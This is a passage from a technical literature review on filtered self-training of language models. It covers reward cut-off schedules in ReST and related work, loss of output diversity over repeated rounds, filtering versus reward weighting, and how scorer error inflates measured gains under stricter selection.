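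*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) uses ReST to train an assistant to decide when to ask a user for clarification, and discards conversations whose answers score below a threshold on F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer. As the model improved, the share below the threshold fell from 66% in the first round to 57% and then 52% on one dataset, and from 25% to 14% and then 11% on another. The share that passed on the first dataset therefore grew from 34% to 48%. If the threshold stayed the same, as the reported figures suggest, a developer could then have raised it without training on less data than in the first round. The experiment does not show whether that would have worked better than using the larger set.

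The closest tests of a rising threshold come from reinforcement learning. In *Trust-Region Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025), a model attempts problems in small groups, at first without help and then with increasingly long openings of a solution. Each group has its own reward threshold, and the researchers compared different sequences:

| Thresholds after the first group | Average score |
|---|---|
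| 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 39.4 |
| 0.45, 0.65, 0.85 | 39.3 |
| 0.55, 0.75, 0.95 | 38.9 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 38.1 |
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 | 37.4 |

The rising and falling sequences contain the same three values, so the 2.0-point difference between them comes from the order. But the thresholds rise with the amount of help the model receives, not as training progresses, because more help makes a high reward easier to reach. The comparison also lacks a constant threshold of 0.9, which would have shown whether strictness alone was enough.

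*Time-R1* (2025), a study of reasoning about dates and times, includes the comparison with a constant strict setting that ReST lacks. The researchers made the reward stricter in phases and compared this with using the final, strict reward from the beginning. They had introduced the easier start because the model was at first too weak to get much reward under the strict rule. On a task that involved filling in missing time expressions, the model with the constant reward levelled off at around 0.70, while the other passed 0.75, a result that favours a gradual rise.

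In image segmentation, where a model has to mark the region that matches a description, *SAM-R1* (2025) reports a similar advantage for tiered thresholds. Tiered thresholds scored 60.2 on one benchmark, compared with 56.5 to 58.6 for three fixed thresholds. On a second benchmark, they beat the best fixed threshold by 0.8 points.

These results make it plausible that ReST's early stages helped, but they do not transfer directly. In reinforcement learning, a failed output can still teach the model to avoid repeating it. A stricter reward also leaves the number of outputs unchanged, whereas a stricter filter on a fixed pool removes training examples. ReST also started from models that could already translate, so it needed an easy start less than a model that seldom earns any reward.

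## Experiments on strict and loose cut-offs in other tasks

ReST's translation runs changed the filter's strictness and the amount of training together. Experiments in mathematics, programming and image generation separate these effects better, although none compares a rising cut-off with a constant one. In the experiment that adjusted the cut-off most directly, the best cut-off went down.

### A search that loosened the filter

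Zeng and colleagues began with Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and trained it for one pass on human solutions to MATH, a set of competition problems. They then ran nine rounds of 500 training steps each. Every round began with the search described earlier for the best balance score. The reward was an answer check plus a step score based on the solution's weakest step. In a second search, they tried cut-offs 0.01 apart instead of 0.1 and spaced the temperatures more closely.

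| Round | Temperature | Cut-off | Cut-off in the finer search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.02 |
| 2 | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.09 |
| 4 | 1.0 | −0.1 | −0.09 |
| 5 | 1.1 | −0.1 | −0.14 |
| 6 | 1.1 | −0.1 | −0.14 |
| 7 | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.14 |
| 8 | 1.1 | −0.1 | −0.15 |
| 9 | 1.1 | −0.1 | −0.06 |

The cut-off dropped by only 0.1, which is about 3% of the possible reward range (−1 to 2) and was the smallest step the first search could take. The finer search loosened the filter gradually until the eighth round and then tightened it again. It raised the final balance score only from 0.679 to 0.684, which suggests that the exact settings mattered little by then.

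Zeng and colleagues also varied the temperature and the cut-off one at a time, keeping the other at its default. The models trained on MATH problems, so GSM8K, the set of grade-school problems, tests how well the training transfers. Scores are the percentage of test problems solved.

| Settings | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on human solutions | 36.6 | 17.0 |
| Fixed: temperature 1.0, cut-off 0 | 46.8 | 23.2 |
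| Fixed: temperature 1.1, cut-off −0.1 | 40.4 | 18.2 |
| Only the cut-off adjusted | 49.1 | 24.6 |
| Only the temperature adjusted | 53.1 | 25.0 |
| Both adjusted | 53.8 | 27.8 |

Adjusting the temperature accounts for most of the gain on GSM8K. Moving the cut-off as well adds only 0.7 points, and perhaps nothing, because the paper's appendix gives the full method's score as 53.1 instead of 53.8. On MATH, moving the cut-off adds 2.8 points, or 14 of the 500 test problems. A score near 25% on 500 problems has a standard error of about 1.9 points, and the paper gives only one score for each setting. The evidence that moving the cut-off helped is therefore weak.

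The run with a fixed temperature of 1.1 and a fixed cut-off of −0.1 scored 13.4 points lower on GSM8K than the full method, which ended with the same settings. The full method used that cut-off in every round except the first, and that temperature in most rounds from the fifth onwards. Unless results vary greatly from run to run, most of the gap must therefore come from the early rounds, when the full method sampled at lower temperatures. A weak model makes more mistakes at a temperature of 1.1, and some of them pass the filter.

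Zeng and colleagues also tried 20 combinations of fixed settings, with cut-offs from −0.4 to 0.4. Some did better than the default, but none matched the full method. They did not try a cut-off that rose from round to round.

The method's advantage also depends on the model. With Mistral-7B, it beat the best competing method by 7.0 points on GSM8K and 3.4 on MATH. With Llama-3.1-8B, a stronger model, the margins were 1.4 and 1.0. The method can work without an adjustable cut-off. On programming problems and multiple-choice science questions, where answers were scored only as right or wrong and the search could change only the temperature, it beat the same training with fixed settings by about 2 points.

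### Why the cut-off fell here and rose in ReST

A higher temperature lowers the typical score, which makes a constant cut-off stricter, so the search may have lowered the cut-off to compensate. This cannot be the whole explanation, because in a preliminary analysis Zeng and colleagues kept the temperature at 1.0, computed the best cut-off for successive versions of a model, and found that it still tended to fall as training progressed.

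Another difference is that ReST raised its cut-off on a single pool, whereas Zeng and colleagues drew new answers in every round. But new pools should favour a higher cut-off. In the earlier example with uniform rewards, they raised the best cut-off from 0.89 to 0.92.

Unlike ReST, the balance score also penalises a filter that leaves fewer than six correct and distinct answers to a question. If ReST had to keep six translations of each sentence, the cut-off for a sentence with 100 candidates could never rise above the score of the sixth best. The need for six answers could also explain a falling cut-off if the model's answers became more alike, since the balance score does not count duplicates. However, as noted earlier, lowering the cut-off below 0 should admit almost no additional correct answers under the published reward formula.

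The most convincing explanation is that the two methods have different goals. Zeng and colleagues want correct answers, and a correct answer cannot become more correct. Suppose a filter passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the model gets 20% of its answers right, only 43% of the training set is correct, but if it gets 70% right, 88% of the set is correct. A developer can then use a looser filter, and Zeng and colleagues give a similar reason for relaxing theirs as the model improves. ReST is instead meant to raise a graded score as high as possible, so there is a reason to raise the cut-off as long as better translations remain in the pool.

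The two papers' cut-offs are not comparable because their reward scales differ. A cut-off of 0.9 on ReST's scale from 0 to 1 has no equivalent on a scale where a correct answer earns a whole point before the step score is added. Acceptance rates would allow a comparison, but neither paper reports them for each cut-off. Zeng and colleagues may even have accepted a growing share of answers at a constant cut-off because the model improved.

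### More samples and more rounds

Singh and colleagues used right-or-wrong rewards, so their filter was equally strict in every round. They trained Google's PaLM 2 models on 7,500 MATH problems and 2,342 introductory programming problems from the APPS collection. In each round they sampled 32 solutions to each mathematics problem and 64 to each programming problem.

They kept no more than ten correct solutions per problem to stop easy problems from dominating. Without this limit, a mathematics problem the model always solves would supply 32 examples, and one it solves 10% of the time would supply about three. The limit reduces the imbalance from 10:1 to about 3:1. After training, accuracy rose at every level of difficulty, and most on problems the original model had solved 25% to 75% of the time.

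On MATH, test accuracy continued to rise slightly after the first round. On APPS, most of the gain came in the first round, and test accuracy fell in the second. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising on both, so Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, which would affect APPS more because it has about a third as many problems. A filter that became stricter would leave even fewer examples, which could start the decline sooner.

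Singh and colleagues also tested whether one large round could replace several smaller ones. They sampled three times as many solutions from the original PaLM 2-L, the largest model in the study, and trained once. The resulting model scored 40.3% on MATH, compared with 41.0% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three. They restarted from the base model each round, so the third-round model had trained on only the third pool of solutions. Training on solutions from a better model therefore raised accuracy more than training on three times as many from the original model, with the same filter.

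In Chaudhry's experiment on counting problems, repeated sampling also did better, by 3.2 points. The 1.6-point gain on MATH is uncertain because accuracy may vary between fine-tuning runs. In another test by Singh and colleagues, training on 4,000 questions gave slightly lower accuracy than training on 2,000, which they attribute to this variation. They did not repeat the runs to measure it because that would have cost too much.

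Singh and colleagues took about 5,000 MATH problems that the model had solved at least once. Training on one model-written solution per problem, chosen at random from the correct ones, worked better than training on one human-written solution. Training on several solutions per problem over three rounds worked better still. This suggests that a filter strict enough to leave only one solution per problem loses some of the benefit, although the number of rounds also differed.

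The evidence on restarting from the base model is mixed. Singh and colleagues found that restarting gave better transfer to HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, after they trained one of the smaller PaLM 2 models on APPS. Zeng and colleagues found no such advantage when they tested models trained on MATH on GSM8K. With the answer check as the only filter, restarting gave 40.5%, continuing 42.8%, and continuing without resetting the optimiser 44.0%. When they added the step scores, all three methods scored between 46% and 47%.

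### Reward, fluency and the learning rate

*RAFT* identifies the learning rate as an important control, along with the share of outputs kept. In one experiment, LLaMA-7B continued film reviews, and a classifier rewarded positive sentiment. Once the reward passed a certain level, the fluency and variety of the text fell sharply. The share of outputs kept was the same throughout, so repeated training on selected outputs can cause this damage even when the selection rule doesn't change.

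To limit the damage, the researchers stopped training before perplexity rose by more than 5%. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts real text, in this case film reviews, so a rise suggests the model is moving away from natural writing. With a lower learning rate, the reward rose with a smaller increase in perplexity. With a higher rate and everything else unchanged, the trade-off between reward and perplexity was worse than with PPO, the online reinforcement learning method.

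This matters for ReST, which lowered the learning rate each time it raised the cut-off, so some of the stability that seems to come from the gradual schedule may come from the smaller updates. The RAFT paper is less helpful for comparing methods because its text describes RAFT as having the better trade-off, while its results table lists an average reward of 0.43 for RAFT and 1.03 for PPO at the same perplexity.

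### Filtering compared with weighting by reward

Instead of counting every output that passes a cut-off equally, a developer can weight each output by its reward. Singh and colleagues describe both approaches as maximising the same quantity:

$$\sum_{y} f(R(y))\,\log \pi(y)$$

Here π(y) is the probability that the new model assigns to output y, and f is any non-negative function that never decreases as the reward rises. A filter sets f to 1 above the cut-off and 0 below it. Reward-weighted regression uses a smooth function, often an exponential, so an excellent output counts for more than an acceptable one. The two methods can be identical when outputs are rewarded only as right or wrong.

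Chen, Hansen-Estruch and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training*, compared the two approaches on BAGEL, a 14-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before producing an image. They wrote prompts of kinds the model often fails on, such as those that specify a number of objects or text to display. They sampled about 100 images for each of roughly 3,500 prompts, or 357,300 in total. A separate vision-language model judged whether each image matched its prompt and gave a score between 0 and 1.

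The filter kept images that scored at least 0.5, which were 57.1% of the pool, and weighted them equally. The alternative kept every image and gave it the weight

$$w = e^{5z}, \qquad z = \frac{R-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores. Chen and colleagues applied this weight to the training loss for the text, for the image or for both. They tested the models on GenEval, which checks objects, colours and positions; DPG-Bench, which uses long, detailed prompts; WISE, which requires world knowledge; and a test of how accurately images display written text.

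| Training | GenEval | DPG-Bench | WISE | Text display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 84.01 | 0.70 | 0.020 |
| All images, equal weights | 0.79 | 83.57 | 0.68 | 0.010 |
| Images scoring at least 0.5 | 0.78 | 83.82 | 0.70 | 0.009 |
| Weights on the text loss | 0.79 | 83.84 | 0.69 | 0.057 |
| Weights on the image loss | 0.80 | 83.60 | 0.70 | 0.077 |
| Weights on both losses | 0.83 | 84.37 | 0.72 | 0.189 |

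Filtering did no better than the original model on any of these tests, while weighting both losses gave the best score on all four. The differences on GenEval and text display are the most convincing. On DPG-Bench, scoring the same images twice can change the result by up to 0.3, so a gap of 0.55 is weaker evidence.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the gains came from how they applied the reward in training, not from filtering. But the weighting was also much more selective than the filter. The average weight was 73.9 and the maximum 262, so the total weight was equivalent to keeping 28% of the images at full weight, while the filter kept 57%. If the standard deviation of the scores was 0.4, an image that only just passed the filter would have had about one five-hundredth the weight of a perfect one. Chen and colleagues tested only one cut-off, and a stricter one might have narrowed the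 gap.

The filter also accepted more than half of the incorrect images at a cut-off of 0.5, according to an object detector run on images from a different set of prompts. A higher cut-off could remove more of these mistakes, but only those that the scorer rated lower than good images.

The training runs differed in other ways too. For the text loss, Chen and colleagues divided by the sum of the weights, which kept its overall scale the same. They did not do this for the image loss, so weighting made it about 74 times larger on average, although a cap on the size of each update limited the effect. The learning rate reached its full value after 1,000 steps in the filtered run and after 500 in the run with both losses weighted.

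The run that weighted only the text loss avoids both problems, and it clearly beat the filtered run only on text display. The experiment therefore supports strong weighting of both losses over this loose filter, but does not show that weighting is better than filtering in general.

### Filters for pretraining data

Developers also filter the web documents on which a model first learns language, and researchers disagree about whether larger training runs need looser filters. Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, ranked documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and found that the best share of text to keep rose from 3% at 10²⁰ computing operations to an extrapolated 30% at 10²³. Their extrapolation used runs of up to about 10²² operations, and the shift was much more gradual when they trained models of a fixed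 size for longer. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, found no clear trend after allowing for noise and think the extrapolation probably explains the disagreement. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained repeatedly on a small pool of 670 million tokens. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best with no filter, but even after long training the smallest model, with 15 million, did better with most of the filters than without one. These results transfer only loosely to filtered fine-tuning. Even a poor web document may teach a model new facts or styles, whereas a model's rejected outputs come from what it can already do and may reinforce its mistakes. The researchers also trained each model with one filter throughout, so their results don't show what happens when the strictness changes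 during training.

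## Measurements of diversity over repeated rounds

A model can become more accurate from round to round while its solutions become less diverse. Most researchers who measured diversity during training found that it fell, although few of them made the filter stricter as training went on.

### More accurate models with fewer solutions

In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on human answers to general-knowledge questions, mathematics problems and programming exercises. In every later round, each model wrote 50 answers per problem, and they trained it further on the correct ones. One model, Mistral-7B, improved from 61.8% to 68.9% on GSM8K and from 11.6% to 15.4% on MATH. Gains usually levelled off after four or five rounds, and accuracy sometimes fell slightly.

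They measured the variety of Mistral-7B's answers in three ways:

- **Wording:** the number of different sequences of one to five words.
- **Meaning:** how dissimilar the answers were on average, according to a model that converts each text into a list of numbers.
- **Mathematics:** the share of equations in the answers that were distinct.

All three diversity measures fell over the rounds, among both correct and incorrect answers. Higher accuracy could explain part of the fall in distinct equations, because a larger group of correct answers contains more repeats. But the average difference in meaning also fell, and it does not depend on group size in this way.

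Wu and his co-authors then took the test problems that Mistral-7B had learned to solve since the first round and gave the first-round model up to 64 attempts at each. It solved nearly all of them. They concluded that the later rounds had mainly taught the model to choose better among answers it could already produce. This is more convincing for mathematics and programming than for the general-knowledge questions, which are multiple-choice, so 64 attempts would often include a lucky guess.

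After training on GSM8K, the model also got worse at unfamiliar problems, in this case algebra from MATH. Training instead with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer its correct answers to its incorrect ones, improved overall accuracy in algebra but widened the gap between the easiest and hardest problems. Wu and colleagues suggest that the loss of variety may explain the poorer transfer. The only evidence is that variety and transfer declined over the same rounds, which would also happen if the model had become too specialised in GSM8K's style of problem.

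### Training only on correct answers

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared filtered fine-tuning with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. In each iteration, the model wrote four answers to each of 1,024 mathematics problems. Their version of RAFT, called RAFT++, trained only on the correct answers and limited how far each update could change a token's probability. GRPO also used the incorrect answers, giving answer i the weight

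$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_4)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_4)}$$

where r is the reward. This weight, called the advantage, is positive for correct answers and negative for incorrect ones. If all four answers get the same reward, GRPO learns nothing from that problem.

The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem:

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
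|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO at first, but its progress slowed at around iteration 100, once its entropy was low, and GRPO overtook it. Entropy fell much faster with RAFT++ than with GRPO on both models. The loss in accuracy was small, at 0.2 and 0.8 points.

To test whether the loss of entropy caused the slowdown, Xiong and colleagues let rare tokens in correct answers gain more probability in each update. With the same filter, this change kept the Llama model's entropy steadier and gave better results late in training. This result supports their explanation, although the change also affected the size of the updates.

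Including incorrect answers in training reduces the effect of chance on each update. It does not change the average direction of a small update, because raising the probability of correct answers already lowers that of incorrect ones. When all four answers to a problem are correct, GRPO does not update the model, while RAFT++ makes those four more likely and makes correct solutions that the model happened not to write less likely. These random losses can build up over many iterations, as in genetic drift.

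Small updates, unlike exact fitting, also favour common methods. Suppose a model uses method A for 60% of its answers and method B for 20%, both always correct, and gets the other 20% wrong. In a simplified case with one adjustable score per method, a small update raises A's score three times as much as B's, so the ratio of A to B rises above 3:1.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, separated the two kinds of signal more directly. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using only positive advantages in one run and only negative advantages in another. They averaged the results over five mathematics benchmarks and over two tests of other skills, programming and following instructions:

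| Training signal | Final entropy | Mathematics, one attempt | Mathematics, pass@64 | Other skills, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | not given | 20.4% | 68.4% | 55.3% |
| Both | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% | 52.5% |
| Positive only | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% | 52.5% |
| Negative only | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% | 44.3% |

The positive-only and negative-only models were almost equally accurate on a single attempt. With 64 attempts, the positive-only model solved fewer mathematics problems than the negative-only model on all five benchmarks, and slightly fewer on average than the untrained model. But the negative-only model did much worse on other skills, so high entropy is not always useful.

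The positive-only run still weights problems differently from an ordinary filter. If a share p of the answers to a problem is correct, GRPO gives each correct answer a weight of √((1 − p)/p), which is 3 when p is 10% and 0.33 when p is 90%. A problem at 10% and a problem at 90% therefore have the same total influence. An ordinary filter weights all correct answers equally, which gives the easier problem nine times as much influence, so it favours easy problems more strongly than this experiment did.

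Variety can also fall on problems for which the model has produced no correct answers. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) counts the different final answers that a model gives to its training questions during reinforcement learning. Even on unsolved questions, the count fell below the original model's, which suggests that the loss of variety spread from other questions through the model's shared weights. Eventually, the model in training had solved fewer questions than the original model did with the same number of samples.

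### Sampling different approaches

Filtering can only choose among the answers that a model has written. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026), in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, instead changed how the model produced them. They used Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and 1,833 programming problems that it had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. They compared three ways of sampling:

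- **Independent sampling:** the model answers the same prompt several times.
- **Verbalized Sampling:** the model first lists several approaches and estimates the probability of each.
- **GROOT:** the model first draws up a tree of decisions, such as which algorithm to use, and picks different paths through it.

For the last two methods, a second prompt gave the model one approach and asked it to reason as if it had thought of the approach itself. Gurung and colleagues then trained the model once on the solutions, usually keeping only correct ones, and tested it with ordinary prompts. These are the averages for hard problems from two separate benchmarks:

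| Training data | Correct examples | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | none | 0.2% | 0.9% | 5.2% |
| Independent, 4 samples per problem | 44 | 0.2% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Independent, 64 samples | 749 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 6.5% |
| Independent, 64 samples, higher temperature | 1,080 | 0.3% | 2.1% | 7.9% |
| GROOT, 4 samples | 220 | 1.4% | 6.7% | 15.5% |
| Verbalized Sampling, 4 samples | 194 | 1.8% | 7.6% | 17.5% |
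| Independent, 4 samples, incorrect only | none | 0.2% | 1.3% | 5.5% |
| GROOT, 4 samples, incorrect only | none | 1.1% | 5.0% | 12.8% |
| Verbalized Sampling, 4 samples, incorrect only | none | 1.1% | 5.4% | 14.8% |

Training on 194 correct varied samples worked far better than training on 1,080 correct independent ones, so the number of correct examples cannot explain the advantage of the varied samples. On hard test problems from the same source as the training problems, GROOT and Verbalized Sampling raised pass@64 from 21.9% to 30.5% and 30.2%, respectively. Training on 64 independent samples per problem gave 21.5%.

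Training on varied but incorrect solutions also beat training on correct independent ones. The sets of incorrect solutions were much larger, at roughly 7,000 examples each, but a similarly large set of incorrect independent solutions gave only 5.5%. Varied sampling therefore added 7 to 12 points to pass@64. Removing incorrect solutions added about 3 points when the samples were varied, but nothing when they were independent.

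Some of the gain may come from longer reasoning rather than from variety itself. Models trained on varied samples wrote much longer answers, and 28% to 33% of those answers reached an 8,000-token limit, compared with 3% for models trained on independently drawn samples.

Pass@64 is also an indirect measure of variety. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) point out in *What pass@k Cannot Measure* that it depends only on how likely each answer is to be correct. In their experiment, correct solutions from a GRPO-trained model were 15% less varied in wording than those from the comparison model, yet neither model was consistently ahead on pass@8 or pass@32. In the programming experiment, pass@1 also rose, so the models had become better at solving hard problems and may not have become more varied.

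The benefit was mostly limited to difficult problems. On the full benchmarks, pass@1 fell from 21.8% to about 21%, while pass@64 rose from 34.3% to 40.9% with GROOT and 42.0% with Verbalized Sampling. Doubling the token limit removed the loss in pass@1, which suggests that unfinished answers had caused it.

Gurung and colleagues also tested whether the varied data gave later methods a better starting point. After reinforcement learning, pass@64 on the hard problems reached 18.0% with GROOT and 16.0% with Verbalized Sampling, compared with 10.9% with independent sampling. They then had each model repeatedly combine its own solutions into new ones. On hard problems from the training source, this raised pass@1 from 4.2% to 10.6% for the Verbalized Sampling model and from 0.9% to 3.8% for the independent sampling model.

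Results for a second model, Nemotron3-Nano-4B, were less clear. The varied methods reached a pass@64 of about 20%, compared with 14.9% for the best independent set, but each result came from a single training run. After reinforcement learning, GROOT scored 31.0%, Verbalized Sampling 33.6% and independent sampling 33.3%, so the advantage had disappeared.

### Choosing the best, random or worst outputs

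The same paper also tests graded rewards, which are more relevant to choosing a cut-off. Qwen3-4B wrote plans for the next 200 or so words of a novel. Each plan's score was the percentage by which it reduced the perplexity of the real passage, a measure of how hard the passage is to predict. Gurung and colleagues trained on plans that scored at least 20% and, for comparison, on equally large sets of randomly chosen plans and of the worst plans.

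For independent samples, training on the best, random or worst plans gave results within about one percentage point of one another, measured by how often at least one of 32 new plans scored 10% or more. Selection mattered more for varied samples. With eight attempts, a model trained on GROOT's best plans succeeded on 10.6% of passages, compared with 7.5% for one trained on GROOT's worst plans and 6.8% for one trained on the best independent plans.

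Selecting by reward alone may therefore achieve little when the candidates are nearly the same. A stricter cut-off can pick the best version of an approach already in the pool, but it cannot add a new one. This finding comes from one small model and a single round of training, on a task where high scores were rare, so it does not rule out large gains from filtering elsewhere, such as those in ReST's translation runs.

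The comparison also changed how many passages the plans covered. Only 156 of 6,295 passages had any independent plan that scored at least 15%, so the 952 plans that scored at least 20% must have come from a small share of the passages. A random set of the same size would cover many more. The loss of passages may have offset any benefit from better plans.

### Strict cut-offs, small training sets and repetition

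When the cut-off rises over repeated rounds, diversity could fall because selection is stricter, the training sets are smaller, or the model is trained repeatedly. ReST's stages changed all three at once, but other experiments partly separate their effects.

Repeated rounds of training can reduce variety even without selection by reward. In *No Model Required*, Mitchell (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B write 80 long documents in each of six generations, always on the same 40 topics. In one version, the next model trained on 40 documents chosen at random within each of four genres. By the sixth generation, the text was highly repetitive. But 40 documents is a small training set, so chance losses of variety probably contributed.

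Jin and colleagues varied how many times GRPO updated the model on each batch of samples. With one update per batch, the final entropy was 0.118 and pass@64 in mathematics was 74.4%. With four, entropy was 0.018 and pass@64 was 71.3%, while single-attempt accuracy was about the same. Reusing samples seems to reduce variety somewhat, which matters for schedules that train on the same pool many times.

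They also reduced the number of training problems. Entropy fell as the set shrank, and at most sizes it was lower when the problems were similar. But a model trained on 616 problems was about as accurate as one trained on all 17,000. If a shared cut-off removes whole prompts, variety may therefore fall without a noticeable drop in accuracy. This experiment varied the number of problems, so it does not show what happens when each problem has fewer accepted answers.

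The evidence on how strictness affects diversity is weaker. In the image experiment described earlier, Chen and colleagues found that weighting images by reward, which was more selective than their filter, gave more diverse outputs. Stricter selection therefore does not always mean less diversity, although the runs also differed in other ways.

What the reward measures can also affect diversity. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. It reports that, across 15 tasks, models rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of their original diversity, and models rewarded for programming kept 88%.

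The main experiments changed the following factors:

| Study | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Number of rounds | Right-or-wrong filter |
| Xiong and colleagues | Use of incorrect answers; limits on updates | Four answers per problem |
| Jin and colleagues | Positive or negative signals; updates per batch; set of problems | Right-or-wrong reward |
| Gurung and colleagues | Sampling method; number of samples; choice of answers | One round of training |
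| Chen and colleagues | Filtering or weighting | Pool of images |
| Mitchell | Rule for choosing documents | 40 documents per generation |

None of these studies measures diversity while changing only the cut-off. A researcher could test this by filtering one pool of outputs at several cut-offs, then drawing the same number of accepted outputs per prompt from each filtered set. If a model were trained on each sample for the same amount of time, any difference in the diversity of the models' outputs would come from the cut-off.

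### Ways to preserve variety

Deduplication removes copies and near-copies from the training set. If 90 of 100 accepted solutions are the same and the other ten are all different, keeping one of each reduces the common solution's share from 90% to 9%. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) shows that removing duplicates acts like a diversity bonus, and suggests that it may be necessary when a filter keeps only the top-scoring samples. But deduplication cannot add approaches that are missing from the samples. The largest model that Yuan and colleagues tested, for example, wrote many correct solutions with little variety among them.

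Changing how the model samples can add new approaches, with the strongest results in the programming experiment. With four samples per problem, independent sampling solved 42 of the training problems, a higher temperature solved 60, and GROOT solved 155. GROOT costs about 1.25 times as much per problem because of its extra planning step. At very high temperatures, the model solved fewer problems than at the normal setting. *RefMix* (2026), a paper on image generation, points out that even a larger pool of samples contains only what the current model can produce.

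Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, tested two other changes in reinforcement learning for image generators. Adding random noise to the prompts during training increased diversity by 3% to 15% at the same reward, depending on the measure. Adding noise only during testing did not noticeably help. They also generated twice as many images as they needed and trained on a group with similar rewards, which left out both unusually good and unusually bad images. At the same reward, this gave 9% to 31% more diversity than choosing images with widely spread rewards. This could mean that training on the very best outputs speeds up the loss of diversity, but they did not compare either selection rule with a top-fraction filter.

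**Changing the weight of correct answers** also helps in reinforcement learning. Jin and colleagues reduced this weight whenever entropy fell below 0.2 and increased it when entropy was higher. Final entropy was 0.19 instead of 0.018, and in mathematics single-attempt accuracy rose from 45.0% to 45.7% and pass@64 from 71.3% to 73.2%. Filtered fine-tuning has no negative signal to balance against the accepted answers, so reducing the weight of all of them would mostly slow training.

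**Filtering for variety** selects documents by how little they repeat themselves. Mitchell used an estimate of entropy that needs only the text:

$$\hat{H} = \frac{n\log_2 n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Lambda_i}$$

Here n is the number of words, and Λᵢ is the length of the shortest sequence starting at word i that has not appeared earlier in the document. If a document repeats a 20-word sentence, Λᵢ is at least 21 at the start of the second copy, which lowers the estimate.

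Mitchell compared several filters that all kept 40 of the 80 documents, so the size of the training set could not explain the differences. After six generations, the results relative to random selection were:

| Filter | Distinct three-word sequences | Vocabulary | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text entropy | +42% | +30% | −19% |
| File compression (gzip) | +17% | +17% | −7% |
| Model's uncertainty about the next word | +7% | +4% | −3% |

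The changes in the last row are small enough to be due to chance. After one generation, the model was almost equally certain about every document, so ranking them by its uncertainty was no longer useful. Filtering out documents with many repeated four-word sequences had no measurable benefit either.

The text-entropy filter preserved variety in wording better than it preserved ability. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, fell from 72.9% to about 65% under all three filters in Mitchell's main comparison, including random selection. The text-entropy filter also made no difference on GSM8K or on a broad test of knowledge. An AI judge rated its documents as slightly more coherent than those from random selection, so the extra variety was not just nonsense. Mitchell did not combine the filter with a reward cut-off. A developer who did so would also need a separate measure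 of variety in strategy.

Mixing in original data has good support in theory and in the image experiments by Ferbach and colleagues, where a large share of real images kept the classes balanced. Mitchell's review of earlier work cites a 2024 proof by Gerstgrasser and colleagues that error stays bounded if each generation adds its outputs to all earlier data instead of replacing that data. ReST's rising cut-off removes original examples as well as generated ones. Exempting the original examples would keep them in the training set, but the model would also learn from examples that the reward function scores poorly.

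## Studies of reward error under stricter selection

Every scorer makes errors, so an output can clear a high cut-off because it is good or because its score is too high. Raising the cut-off selects for both quality and scoring error. How much of the gain in score reflects better outputs depends on how the errors are distributed, and above all on how often very large errors occur.

### How much of a measured gain is real

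Suppose that each output's score S is its true quality X plus an error Z, that both are normally distributed, and that they are independent. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected quality of an output with score s:

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid S=s] - \mathbb{E}[X] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}\,\big(s-\mathbb{E}[S]\big)$$

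If quality and error have the same variance, the fraction is one half. In units of the standard deviation of true quality, the top 10% of outputs score 2.48 above the average, but their true quality is 1.24 above it. For the top 1%, the figures are 3.77 and 1.88. Tightening the filter from 10% to 1% therefore adds 1.29 to the measured gain and 0.64 to the true one. The stricter filter selects better outputs, but a developer who trusts the scores will think the improvement is twice as large as it is.

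The scores also predict quality less well among the outputs that pass. The correlation between score and quality is 0.71 in the whole pool but 0.38 within the top 10%, because the filter narrows the range of scores without changing the uncertainty about quality at any given score.

### Rare but large errors

When the scorer's errors are normally distributed, a higher cut-off always raises true quality. A rare flaw in the scorer can reverse this, for example if one output in 1,000 contains something that adds 10 to its score, such as a phrase the reward model greatly overvalues, and these outputs are otherwise of average quality.

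| Share kept | True gain without the flaw | Flawed share of kept outputs | True gain with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.24 | 1% | 1.23 |
| 1% | 1.88 | 10% | 1.72 |
| 0.2% | 2.24 | 50% | 1.19 |
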